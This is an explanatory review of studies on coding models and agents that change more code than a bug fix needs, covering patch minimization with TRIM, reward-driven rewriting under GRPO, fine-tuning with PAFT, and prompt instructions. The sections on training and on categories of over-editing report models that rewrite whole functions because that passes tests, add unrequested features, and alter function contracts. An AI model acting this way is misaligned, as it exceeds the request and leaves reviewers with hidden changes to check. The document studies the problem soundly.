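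Another way to measure over-editing is to take a working patch and remove as much as possible without breaking it. This compares each patch with a smaller version of itself, so differences in task difficulty matter less. In an example from *Reducing AI-Generated CodeSlop via Agent Trajectory Minimization* (Mathai, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), SWE-agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel by changing 21 lines in five places. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they were identical to the human fix.

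Across a larger set of kernel bugs, Mathai and colleagues could remove between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines, depending on the agent. They left out single-edit patches, which their method can't shorten, so the share across all successful patches would be lower. But the method removes only whole edits, so it misses unneeded lines inside an edit that also contains the fix.

They also tried to shorten patches that SWE-agent wrote with Claude Sonnet 4 for SWE-bench Verified. Of the 327 patches that still passed the benchmark's hidden tests afterward, 90 (about a quarter) became shorter and 237 had nothing to remove.

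The researchers removed 20.0% of the changed lines in files that already existed, and 63.5% when new files were included. Scripts that the agent had written to reproduce the bug made up half of all the removed lines, and build and configuration files made up another 36%. The 20% figure better indicates how much unneeded code is mixed in with the fix, because a reviewer can easily delete a leftover script.

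Benchmark results can't show how often unrequested changes reach people working on real projects. Mathai and colleagues cite reports from developers who had to simplify or reject agents' patches because of unnecessary changes. Goel and colleagues cite research in which agents' pull requests often needed a reviewer's involvement or later rework. But reviewers also send back patches that are wrong, so the amount of rework doesn't measure unrequested refactoring, formatting or extra files.

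### Newer models and real bugs

The newest models in Zhu and colleagues' study and in PDB are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's result in Copilot CLI is reassuring about whole projects, but it doesn't show whether the model would fix a one-line bug by changing one line. We can't infer this from the older scores either, because excess distance has both risen and fallen between successive versions of the same developer's models.

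The function-level evidence also comes mostly from short Python functions with planted bugs. PDB reports that precision falls as programs get longer, but bug recall and pass rates fall too, so failed fixes may explain some of the drop in precision.

Zhu and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models on real bugs from Java projects, each confined to a single method. Before training to edit minimally, the models had an average excess of 0.114 and 0.105, so over-editing also occurs outside planted Python bugs. However, the models fixed only 7.4% and 14.9% of the bugs, so these averages cover a small and probably easy part of the set.

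## Why do models change more than was asked?

Training that rewards a model only for passing tests is the best-supported cause, because it increased over-editing in a controlled experiment. When agents work on whole projects, some of the unneeded changes are left over from their earlier attempts. The evidence for other proposed causes is weaker, and several causes could affect the same model.

### Rewards that check only correctness

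Ke and colleagues used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B, to repair Python and Verilog programs. Each repair earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, regardless of how much code it changed. As training went on, the models fixed more bugs but also changed more code. Eventually, the number of changed lines exceeded 60% of the buggy program's length.

The table shows the results before and after training, as percentages. Fix_1@1 counts only correct repairs that are no larger than the reference repair.

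| Model and language | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Fix_1@1 before | Fix_1@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36 | 68.37 | 36.70 | 8.49 |
| 7B, Python | 86.28 | 89.82 | 60.67 | 47.44 |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91 | 47.90 | 34.08 | 18.55 |
| 3B, Python | 53.78 | 80.52 | 33.72 | 34.27 |

Dividing fix_1@1 by pass@1 gives the share of correct repairs that were minimal. That share fell from 64% to 12% for the 7B model on Verilog. It fell from 63% to 43% for the 3B model on Python, even though fix_1@1 barely changed.

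Before training, the 7B model could make many of the small Verilog fixes that it later stopped making. Given ten attempts per task, it produced at least one minimal repair on 54% of the tasks before training and on only 10% afterward. The share of tasks it could repair at all stayed at about 73%. So training made correct answers more frequent without widening the range of bugs the model could fix, and it replaced small fixes with larger ones.

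Ke and colleagues also trained the same models with an edit penalty, keeping the data, number of training steps and other settings unchanged. The 7B model then reached a fix_1@1 of 68.11% on Verilog, so the reward must account for the difference.

A rewrite is an easy route to a passing answer because it doesn't require finding the bug. The prompt in this experiment included a description of the problem, so the model could solve it from scratch. For `pair_sums`, it could write:

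```
def pair_sums(xs):
    return [a + b for a, b in zip(xs, xs[1:])]
```

This version pairs each number with the next and adds the two. It passes the test, and a model could write it without noticing the wrong number in the original.

GRPO then reinforces whichever approach passes more often. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, five of them local edits and five rewrites. Two local edits and four rewrites pass, so the average reward is 0.6. Each passing attempt is 0.4 above the average and each failing one is 0.6 below it. These differences sum to −1.0 for the local edits and +1.0 for the rewrites, so training shifts the model toward rewriting, even though the reward does not depend on the size of an edit. This explanation assumes that rewrites pass more often because models are better at writing code from scratch than at finding faults, which is plausible, but the experiment did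 not test it directly.

Ke and colleagues illustrate the problem with `closest_integer`, a function that takes a number as text and rounds it to the nearest integer. It should round halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy version rounds halves the wrong way:

```
def closest_integer(value):
    from math import floor, ceil
    if value.count('.') == 1:
        # remove trailing zeros
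        while (value[-1] == '0'):
            value = value[:-1]
    num = float(value)
    if value[-2:] == '.5':
        if num > 0:
            res = floor(num)
        else:
            res = ceil(num)
    elif len(value) > 0:
        res = int(round(num))
    else:
        res = 0
    return res
```

The fix is to swap `floor` and `ceil`, which changes two lines. The model trained with the edit penalty did exactly that. The model trained only for correctness replaced the whole function:

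```
import math
def closest_integer(value):
    num = float(value)
    if num - math.floor(num) == 0.5:
        return math.ceil(num)
    elif math.ceil(num) - num == 0.5:
        return math.floor(num)
    else:
        return round(num)
```

The rewrite rounds 14.5 correctly but turns −14.5 into −14. Any number that ends in .5 meets the first condition, so the second branch, which would have rounded down, never runs. The original code already treated positive and negative halves separately, but the rewrite dropped that distinction. An over-edit has to work, so this is strictly a wrong fix, but it shows how a model can lose a necessary distinction when it starts again.

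The tendency to rewrite also carried over to another language. After correctness-only training on Python, a model made larger edits to Verilog code, and its pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. Its fix_1@1 fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with another small model, Qwen3 4B. On unfamiliar types of bug, its excess edit distance averaged 0.189 after training with a correctness-only reward and 0.050 after training with an edit penalty. This comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it can't show whether the correctness-only reward increased over-editing or didn't reduce it.

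It is harder to say how much a correctness-only reward explains over-editing by leading commercial models. Ke and colleagues' 7B model already changed more than necessary in 36% of its correct Verilog repairs before their training began, so this reward can't be the only cause. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* describes GPT-5.1-Codex and two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 as "pass-oriented" because they pass many tests but edit imprecisely. Correctness-only rewards would produce that pattern, but the benchmark doesn't examine how developers trained these models.

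### Fine-tuning that treats every token alike

Yang and colleagues trace over-editing to the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For an example answer of *n* tokens, it is:

```
loss = -(1/n) * sum of log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)
```

The loss weights every token equally, whether the token copies code or corrects it. If the example answer is Patch A, nearly all its tokens copy the buggy function and one corrects it. Patch B first differs from Patch A at the start of the function's body, where it has `xs` instead of `return`. That token determines whether a line of unrequested code follows, but it is only one of a few dozen terms in the average.

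Yang and colleagues give an example from a Java library that processes command-line options. A loop should skip any option whose value doesn't mean "yes", but the buggy code stops the loop instead. The fix is to replace `break` with `continue`. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at first rewrote the loop's condition, moved another statement, and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it made the right fix and passed, but also added an unnecessary check for missing or empty values. After training with a loss that gives extra weight to copied tokens, it changed only the one word.

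The example fits the explanation, but it is a single bug. Yang and colleagues' method also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in that it trains on the prompt as well as the answer and presents examples with small edits first. They caution that their main comparison therefore doesn't show how much the extra weight contributes.

Evidence also suggests that the ordinary loss can teach small edits when all the examples are minimal. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on exact reversals of planted bugs, and its average excess was only 0.002 on the types of bug included in its training data. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the weighting of tokens. In Yang and colleagues' training data, the median example adds and deletes 11 lines in total, and about a third add and delete 18 or more. Some of those bugs may need long fixes, but the data still trains a model on many large edits.

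### A local fix or a more robust function?

A model may also find the bug and then improve the function, as if it had been asked for robust code. To see what large repairs contain, Zhu and colleagues examined the 530 passing repairs with an excess of 0.5 or more from their run of 10,000 attempts. GPT-5.5 proposed five categories of over-editing and sorted the repairs into them. A repair could belong to more than one category.

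| Category | What the model does | Share of repairs | Share without GPT-5.5's own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | Adds broad checks, validation or fallbacks | 64.2% | 53.0% |
| Data-flow rewrite | Solves the task again in a different way | 63.2% | 69.7% |
| Contract drift | Changes the function's outputs or side effects | 34.7% | 29.7% |
| Feature accretion | Adds extras such as plots or reports | 23.6% | 30.0% |
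| Dependency fallback | Adds backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Patch B would count as defensive generalization because it drops missing values, and as contract drift because it returns floating-point numbers.

In one case of feature accretion, DeepSeek V3.2 was repairing a function that drew a plot. The bug needed only two corrections, to the number of samples and to an index, but the model built a new figure with scattered points, a theoretical curve, lines for the mean and standard deviation, a legend and a grid.

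Contract drift is more dangerous. One function wrote each measurement of processor usage on its own line of a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also made the function collect all the measurements and write them as a single list. The repair passed the tests, but any program that read the file line by line could now fail.

GPT-5.5 wrote many of these repairs itself. Leaving them out changes the percentages, but defensive generalization and data-flow rewrites remain the two largest categories. When five models independently sorted a sample of 500 repairs, they agreed well on every category except contract drift, where agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.40). The categories also seem specific to over-editing, because GPT-5.5 assigned none of them to 98.3% of the passing repairs that had no excess.

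Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model is doing a different task from the one the benchmark measures. Their best evidence is that telling models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by a third, which shows that they could make smaller edits than they did by default. But an instruction can suppress a habit whatever its origin, so this result doesn't rule out the influence of training rewards. A model could have learned to write robust code because robust code passes more tests.

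The benchmark's prompt included both the "fix and complete" wording and an instruction to use the function's documentation to understand the requirements. A model that compares the code with its documentation and fills in what seems to be missing is partly following those instructions.

Some types of bug lead to larger edits than others. Zhu and colleagues list six types that stand out:

| Planted bug | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
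|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong slice boundary | 0.874 | 0.353 | 1.25 |
| Wrong list index | 0.780 | 0.244 | 1.14 |
| Reversed sort order | 0.709 | 0.239 | 0.80 |
| Wrong comparison | 0.799 | 0.210 | 0.78 |
| Inverted condition | 0.778 | 0.207 | 1.46 |
| Damaged check for a special case | 0.791 | 0.205 | 0.94 |

A slice takes part of a list, such as its second to fifth items. If a slice stops one item early, the smallest fix is to change one boundary. But the mistake can also suggest that the code doesn't handle short lists safely, so a model may add length checks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity explains the large edits. Difficulty alone can't explain them, because models repaired slice bugs more often than any other type in the table.

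The figure for slices is less reliable than the others because only three of the benchmark's 400 original tasks contain a slice bug. Zhu and colleagues used their larger set for this kind of analysis, but the slice result may still depend on a few programs. The other five types have similar excesses, from 0.205 to 0.244, so their exact order means little.

### Code written in another style

Models have their own habits of style, such as how they name variables and handle errors. When a model edits code written in a different style, it may bring the code closer to its own habits while making the requested change. In an example from *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), Olmo3 7B edited a function written by Qwen3.5 35B and needlessly renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`.

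To see whether this happens regularly, the researchers had five models edit one another's code. They started with pull requests to projects written in Rust and found usable tests for 2,458 of the changed functions. Each model then wrote its own version of these functions as they were before the change. It worked from a description of each function, the function's inputs and outputs, and the surrounding code, without access to the developer's version.

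If a model's version failed the tests, the model could repair it over several rounds. One copy of the model saw the developer's code and described the problem in words. Another copy made the repair from that description without seeing the developer's code, so the developer's style was less likely to carry over into the new version. The researchers also discarded any version that overlapped with the original by more than 50%.

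Finally, all five models made the pull request's change to every remaining version, including their own. The researchers standardized the formatting, removed comments, and counted the characters that each model changed. For each task, they scaled the results so that the smallest of the five edits scored 0 and the largest scored 1. The table gives the averages, with each model's edits to its own code in bold.

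| Author of the code | Edited by Qwen3.5 35B | Edited by GPT-OSS 20B | Edited by Olmo3 7B | Edited by Olmo3.1 32B | Edited by Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | **0.24** | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.27 | **0.30** | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.38 | 0.39 | **0.60** | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.59 | **0.25** | 0.33 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.32 | **0.32** |

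Four of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Pairing each with the four other authors gives 16 comparisons, and in 14 of them the model changed its own code less than the other author's. Both exceptions involve Olmo3 7B, which made slightly smaller edits to code by Olmo3.1 32B and Haiku 4.5 than to its own.

Seven of the 16 differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. If authorship made no difference, about one would be significant by chance. The tests don't correct for making 16 comparisons, and at most three of the differences would remain significant under the strictest common correction. The overall pattern is therefore stronger evidence than any single pairing.

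Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the only closed model in the study, was an exception to the pattern, making smaller edits to the code of three other models than to its own. Zhong and colleagues leave the reason open, and with only one closed model they can't tell whether Haiku is unusual.

Differences between the tasks could also explain part of the gap. Each model edited its own code only for functions it had managed to write, which ranged from 68 tasks for Olmo3 7B to 549 for Qwen3.5. The comparison also includes edits that failed the tests, so a larger edit to another model's code could result from failing to understand that code. The researchers varied the code's author but not its style directly, so style is only one possible reason for the difference.

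Even if style is the reason, it matters less than which model does the editing. Olmo3 7B scored between 0.54 and 0.66 regardless of the code's source, while no other model scored above 0.39.

### Leftovers from an agent's search

Coding agents often go through several rounds of editing and testing before they find a fix. If an agent doesn't undo its failed attempts, they remain in the final patch. Mathai and colleagues developed TRIM, a method to find and remove these leftover edits.

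An agent could have produced Patch B by leaving a failed first fix in place. Suppose it first suspects missing values, adds the conversion line and runs the test, which still fails. It then changes the 2 to a 1 and stops when the test passes.

TRIM uses the record of the agent's run to group its edits into rounds, each made between one test run and the next. It removes the whole last round and reruns the tests. If they still pass and the patch is shorter, the round stays out. Otherwise, TRIM restores it and moves to the round before. In the example, removing the second round brings back the bug, so TRIM restores that round. Removing the first round leaves Patch A, which passes.

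After checking whole rounds, TRIM checks all the edits to each file together, and then each edit individually. Its stricter form continues until the remaining set of edits is 1-minimal.

Mathai and colleagues applied TRIM to patches from four agents that had fixed bugs in the Linux kernel. The table shows how much shorter the patches were after TRIM had removed only whole rounds and after it had finished.

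| Agent | Lines removed with whole rounds | Lines removed in total |
|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% |
| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% |

Mathai and colleagues attribute the unneeded edits to the agent's search, but these results only partly support that explanation. Between a third and two-thirds of the removed lines, depending on the agent, came from rounds that were removed entirely. The rest came from rounds that also contained something necessary. The agent may have added those lines alongside the fix, as a model does when it over-edits in a single reply.

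The 21-line kernel patch described in the previous section contains both kinds of excess. SWE-agent's first two rounds failed and left unneeded code behind. The third succeeded with three edits, only one of which was necessary.

A simpler method, adapted from delta debugging, ignores the agent's history and tries removing different combinations of changes from the finished patch. It shortened CrashFixer's patches by 31.5%, compared with 32.9% for TRIM, a difference small enough to be due to chance. TRIM needed only about half as many test runs, which matters because testing one version of the kernel takes about 30 minutes. The agent's history therefore helps find unneeded edits with fewer tests, but an edit that can be removed didn't necessarily come from an abandoned attempt.

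Agents were also poor at removing unneeded edits when asked. Mathai and colleagues gave an agent running Gemini 3 Flash the same tests and asked it to shorten the patches. The agent removed between 2.1% and 13.4% of the lines, depending on the prompt and on which agent had written the patches. Between 3.8% and 44.9% of its attempts were invalid, for example because they brought back the bug or made the patch longer. This suggests that agents leave unneeded edits partly because they can't easily tell which edits matter.

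On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM removed a fifth of the changed lines in existing files, and 18 of the shortened patches became identical to the developer's fix. In one of them, the agent had changed three files in five places to fix a bug that needed a single new line. Only three of the 330 successful patches failed the benchmark's hidden tests after shortening.

TRIM did much less to make the remaining code concise. Mathai and colleagues also counted the wordy or redundant lines that the agent had added to the project's source code. TRIM removed only 19% of these lines from the 90 patches it shortened. The rest were part of how the agent wrote edits that the patch needed.

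Code left over from failed attempts can't explain the over-editing of single functions in Zhu and colleagues' study, because the models answered in a single reply. But repeated attempts don't seem to correct the problem. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, letting models try again or work as agents raised the pass rate, while edit precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached a precision of only about 50%, even though it could run the tests.

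### A preference for elaborate answers

Developers also train models on feedback from people or other models. If these raters prefer answers that look thorough, training could reward input checks, extra features and general tidying. This would be especially likely if the raters saw only the finished code and not how much of it changed.

This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies discussed here tests it on code. To test it directly, researchers could show reviewers two correct patches of different sizes, record which one they rate higher, and check whether training on those ratings makes a model's edits larger.

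The closest evidence suggests that people prefer smaller edits, since programmers who compared patches for Zhu and colleagues usually chose the smaller one. But they were judging ease of review and faithfulness to the original code. People asked only to pick the better answer may still prefer the one with more safeguards, and a model acting as a judge may have its own biases.

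## Do instructions, more reasoning or larger models prevent it?

Asking a model to keep the existing code usually makes its edits smaller, but it doesn't eliminate over-editing, and some models barely respond or start failing more tests. More reasoning and larger models have no consistent effect. A tool can also remove unneeded changes from a finished patch, but only those it can undo without making a test fail.

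### Adding one instruction to the prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested their 50 model settings a second time with one change to the prompt. They added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request to fix and complete the function.

Excess edit distance fell in all 50 settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 settings, by 2.3 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 3.1).

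The pass rate may be higher because a model that rewrites less has fewer chances to break working code. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (PDB) team inspected failed patches that contained some correct edits and found that 39.2% had fixed every planted bug but introduced a new one.

The instruction had the largest effect on models that over-edit heavily. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell only from 0.075 to 0.059. But GPT-5.5 with the instruction still made larger edits than Opus 4.7 without it, so the choice between these two models mattered more than the instruction.

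Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.790 | 0.123 | 0.317 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.803 | 0.074 | 0.249 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 0.813 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.808 | 0.035 | 0.130 |
| Change at most three lines | 0.793 | 0.024 | 0.060 |

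The three-line limit gave the smallest edits, but this benchmark suits it unusually well because every bug can be fixed by changing one or two lines. If a bug needed a ten-line fix, the model would have to break the limit or leave the bug in place. The instruction "Make the smallest possible patch" avoids this problem and did nearly as well.

PDB's standard prompt is stricter. It tells the model to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits, leave correct lines and comments alone, and not write a new solution from the problem description. When the researchers instead used a prompt that only asked the model to debug the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro's edit precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Gemini's high rank on the benchmark therefore depends heavily on the stricter prompt.

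### Why some studies found less benefit

Ke and colleagues added a similar sentence, asking the model to "make minimal changes to the buggy code", and got mixed results. The table shows percentages without and with the sentence. fix_1@1 counts only minimal repairs.

| Model and language | Pass@1 without | Pass@1 with | Fix_1@1 without | Fix_1@1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Python | 84.51 | 86.89 | 52.20 | 62.56 |
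| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 90.73 | 92.20 | 44.88 | 63.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Python | 86.28 | 87.23 | 60.67 | 66.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Python | 53.78 | 50.91 | 33.72 | 32.13 |
| GPT-4, Verilog | 69.52 | 55.99 | 2.30 | 22.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Verilog | 56.65 | 68.01 | 19.06 | 42.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Verilog | 57.36 | 57.07 | 36.70 | 38.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Verilog | 45.91 | 44.53 | 34.08 | 34.20 |

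With the instruction, GPT-4's pass rate on Verilog fell by 13.5 points. Without it, only about 3% of GPT-4's correct Verilog repairs were minimal, compared with 62% in Python, so it seems to have solved most Verilog tasks by rewriting the code. The instruction discouraged rewriting, and GPT-4 often failed to find a small fix on its first attempt. With ten attempts per task, the pass rate fell by only about five points, from 89.5% to 84.4%, so GPT-4 could still fix most of these bugs under the instruction.

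Language and wording alone can't explain this result, because the same sentence raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's Verilog pass rate by 11 points. Model strength explains more of the table. The two commercial models gained 10 to 23 points in fix_1@1, Qwen 7B gained 6 points in Python and about 1 in Verilog, and Qwen 3B gained almost nothing. But strength doesn't fully explain the result either, because Zhu and colleagues found that their instruction reduced excess edits across the Qwen2.5-Coder series, which includes small models.

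Zhong and colleagues tested a longer instruction on Olmo3 7B, the model that over-edited most in their study of Rust code. The instruction was to change only what the edit required and, where possible, to leave alone things such as control flow, variable names and the style of error handling. Five models had written the functions to be edited. On a scale where 0 is the smallest edit to a function and 1 the largest, the average edit shrank by 0.01 to 0.03 for functions from three of those models and grew by 0.04 and 0.07 for functions from the other two.

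The effect on correctness was just as uneven. On Haiku 4.5's code, the share of edits that passed every test rose from 12.4% to 19.3%. On Olmo3 7B's own code, it fell from 24.1% to 12.7%, although that comparison covers only 79 tasks.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompting can't consistently reduce edit size, but their evidence supports this only for one small model, Olmo3 7B, and one prompt. The tasks were also much harder for that model than fixing planted bugs was for the models in Zhu and colleagues' study. Without the strict instruction, Olmo3 7B passed at most 24% of the tasks, whichever author's code it was given. A model that can't work out the requested change is also unlikely to identify which lines it can leave alone.

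Placement could matter too. Zhong and colleagues put their list in the system prompt, which holds general instructions, and left the edit request unchanged. The other two studies added a short instruction to the end of the request. No study has varied the model, language, wording and placement separately, so anyone relying on such an instruction should check the pass rate as well as the diff size.

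### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning might help a model locate a bug, but the model could also use it to think of more improvements. Zhu and colleagues' results include 20 pairs of settings that differ mainly in reasoning. Without the preservation instruction, the average excess edit distance was lower with reasoning in 12 pairs and higher in 8. With the instruction, it was lower in 13 and higher in 7. The table shows seven of these pairs.

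| Model | No instruction, reasoning off | No instruction, reasoning on | Instruction, reasoning off | Instruction, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.129 | 0.145 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.267 | 0.182 | 0.254 | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 0.159 |
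| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 0.285 | 0.226 |

Each of these averages covers only the tasks passed in that setting. For some of the models, Zhu and colleagues also compared only tasks that both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions solved. Without the instruction, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of these models but slightly increased them for Opus 4.7. With reasoning, GPT-5.5's edits were about the same size but added noticeably more complexity.

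Reasoning may help some models follow the instruction. The instruction cut GPT-5.4's excess by 43% with reasoning on and 13% with it off. Across all 50 settings, it cut the average excess by 38% with reasoning and 29% without. The two groups don't contain the same models, so this difference is only weak evidence.

PDB's results include reasoning and ordinary versions of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. The reasoning versions' pass rates were 8 and 9 points higher, but their precision was 3 and 5 points lower. Failed fixes count against precision, so fixing more bugs should have raised it. The reasoning versions most likely also made more unneeded edits.

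### Do larger models edit less?

Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally passed more tasks, but their successful repairs did not get steadily smaller. Excess distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

The increase doesn't seem to come from larger models solving harder tasks, where large edits are more likely and could raise the average. In a separate run, the 32-billion-parameter model again had a higher excess than the 14-billion-parameter model (0.155 against 0.135), although it passed slightly fewer tasks. In the same run, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model had an excess of 0.220, compared with 0.159 for the 30-billion-parameter one, and it also passed fewer tasks.

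The preservation instruction made more difference than these changes in size. It lowered the 480-billion-parameter model's score to 0.138, below the smaller model's score without the instruction. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder models fixed too few bugs for a fair comparison.

### More attempts and test feedback

Extra attempts raised pass rates in PDB but did not make edits more precise, even for Claude Code, the most precise agent tested. On a sample of 500 programs, models could make up to three revisions and see their earlier failed answers. Precision was often lower in a second version of the experiment, which also gave them the tests and error messages.

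The stopping rule may contribute to over-editing. In the first version, the process ended as soon as a revision passed the tests. If a model's first successful answer to `pair_sums` is Patch B, the process ends with the unrequested conversion line still in the code. When an answer fails, the error message shows that something is still wrong, but not which earlier edits were unnecessary, so the model can keep changing more code until the tests pass.

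Once the tests pass, a loop could prompt the model to shorten its patch. But in the kernel experiments described earlier, an agent asked to do this removed few lines and sometimes brought back the bug.

### Returning only the changed code

In most of these experiments, the model had to return the whole function or program. It therefore had to copy every line that it wanted to keep, and it could alter any of them while copying. Many coding tools instead let a model return a diff or a search-and-replace edit. For Patch A, which only corrects the range, the edit could be:

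```
find:     len(xs) - 2
replace:  len(xs) - 1
```

The tool copies everything else from the original file. This prevents accidental changes outside the replaced text, such as a reworded comment or a lost blank line. It also makes some deliberate changes less convenient. To rename a variable, for example, the model has to specify every place the name appears.

But the format doesn't limit what the model puts in the replacement. The model could write Patch B by adding one more edit, or replace the entire function in a single edit. SWE-agent gives models tools for editing files in place, yet the kernel patch described earlier, which it produced, changed 21 lines when three were enough.

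Ke and colleagues note that models working on whole files or projects usually produce patches, which fits the goal of keeping edits small. They did not test whether the patch format reduces over-editing. None of the four studies compared here tested this directly by giving the same model the same bugs and changing only the output format, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

### Removing unneeded changes afterward

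A tool can also shorten a finished patch by undoing changes that aren't needed to pass the tests, as in the kernel study. Such a tool would turn Patch B into Patch A by removing the conversion line.

Undoing unnecessary changes with a tool works best when they are separate from the fix. Most of the imprecise patches that PDB's researchers inspected changed correct code, and about 10% added a redundant check. A tool could undo many of these changes, though it might have to undo several together. For example, restoring a variable's old name in only one place would break the program.

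Another 8% of the patches rewrote the solution completely. The method can remove little from these patches, because each part of the new solution may depend on the others. For example, undoing the only changed line in the version of `pair_sums` that uses `zip` brings back the bug. Line-by-line removal also can't separate an unneeded conversion from a necessary correction on the same line.

The tool also relies on the tests to decide which edits are unneeded. Suppose the programmer had asked the model to fix the range and skip missing values, but the only test was still `pair_sums([1, 2, 3]) == [3, 5]`. The tool would delete the line that skips missing values, because the test passes without it, leaving half of the request undone. In about 2% of the patches that PDB's researchers inspected, the extra edit had fixed a real bug that the original tests missed, so removing it would have brought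 the bug back.

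## Can models learn small edits from examples and preference pairs?

Small models can learn from examples to make smaller repairs, and they often also fix more bugs. The evidence for preference pairs is weaker. Training on them barely changed the size of edits in one system, and in another experiment it made edits much smaller but lowered the pass rate.

Both methods are offline, meaning that the model learns from a fixed set of answers and not from attempts that it makes during training.

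### Giving copied code more weight

PAFT, Yang and colleagues' version of supervised fine-tuning, gives extra weight to the tokens the model should copy. It needs only pairs of buggy and fixed programs. The researchers used 1,535 pairs, for problems ranging from introductory exercises to difficult programming contests.

PAFT first aligns the two programs in each pair. It finds the longest run of tokens that they share, then repeats the search on the code before and after that run until nothing more matches. The training loss is:

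```
loss = sum(m[t] * w[t] * -log p(token t | earlier tokens)) / sum(m[t] * w[t])
```

The weight `w[t]` is 2 for a token in the fixed code that matches the buggy code, and 1 for any other token. The mask `m[t]` is 1 if a token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. Ordinary fine-tuning usually includes only the answer in the loss, but PAFT also includes the prompt, which contains the buggy code.

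PAFT also sorts the examples by the number of lines they add and delete. In each pass through the data, the model starts with the smallest diffs and ends with the largest.

The command-line bug described earlier, which Defects4J lists as Cli-28, shows which tokens get the extra weight. In simplified form, the faulty loop is:

```
for each option:
    if its value does not mean "yes":
        break
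    add the option
```

The fix for Cli-28 replaces `break` with `continue`. Cli-28 is a test case, but if a similar pair appeared in the training data, the alignment would match everything except that word. Each copied token would have a weight of 2, and `continue` would have a weight of 1. If the model added a check for empty values, as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, it would depart from the example at a copied token, where errors are weighted twice as heavily.

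For a very small fix, though, the weighting barely increases the copied tokens' share of the answer's loss. Patch A's function body has 26 tokens, 25 of them copied. Doubling the weight of the copied tokens raises each one's share only from 3.8% to 3.9%, while the share of the one new token, the corrected number, falls from 3.8% to 2.0%. The weighting matters more when the edit is large. If half of an answer's tokens are new, the copied half's share rises from 50% to 67%, so the model learns less from the new code.

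### Results on Java bugs

Yang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on Defects4J and on HumanEval-Java, a set of single buggy functions. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage and the average number of characters changed in passing repairs. Each cell lists the results for the untrained model, ordinary fine-tuning and PAFT, in that order.

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Characters changed |
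|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Defects4J | 9.7 / 10.2 / 13.0 | 190.7 / 101.8 / 68.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Defects4J | 7.9 / 6.8 / 10.1 | 137.9 / 110.2 / 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Defects4J | 5.8 / 6.1 / 10.1 | 142.9 / 93.5 / 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HumanEval-Java | 44.8 / 51.3 / 57.3 | 257.7 / 76.0 / 69.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B, HumanEval-Java | 30.9 / 33.0 / 50.4 | 233.3 / 100.4 / 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval-Java | 11.0 / 19.1 / 21.7 | 285.2 / 112.8 / 103.3 |

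PAFT has the highest pass rate and the smallest edits in every row. But ordinary fine-tuning on repaired programs accounts for most of the reduction in edit size in five of the six rows, and for 84% to 96% of it on HumanEval-Java, even though many of the training examples contain large edits.

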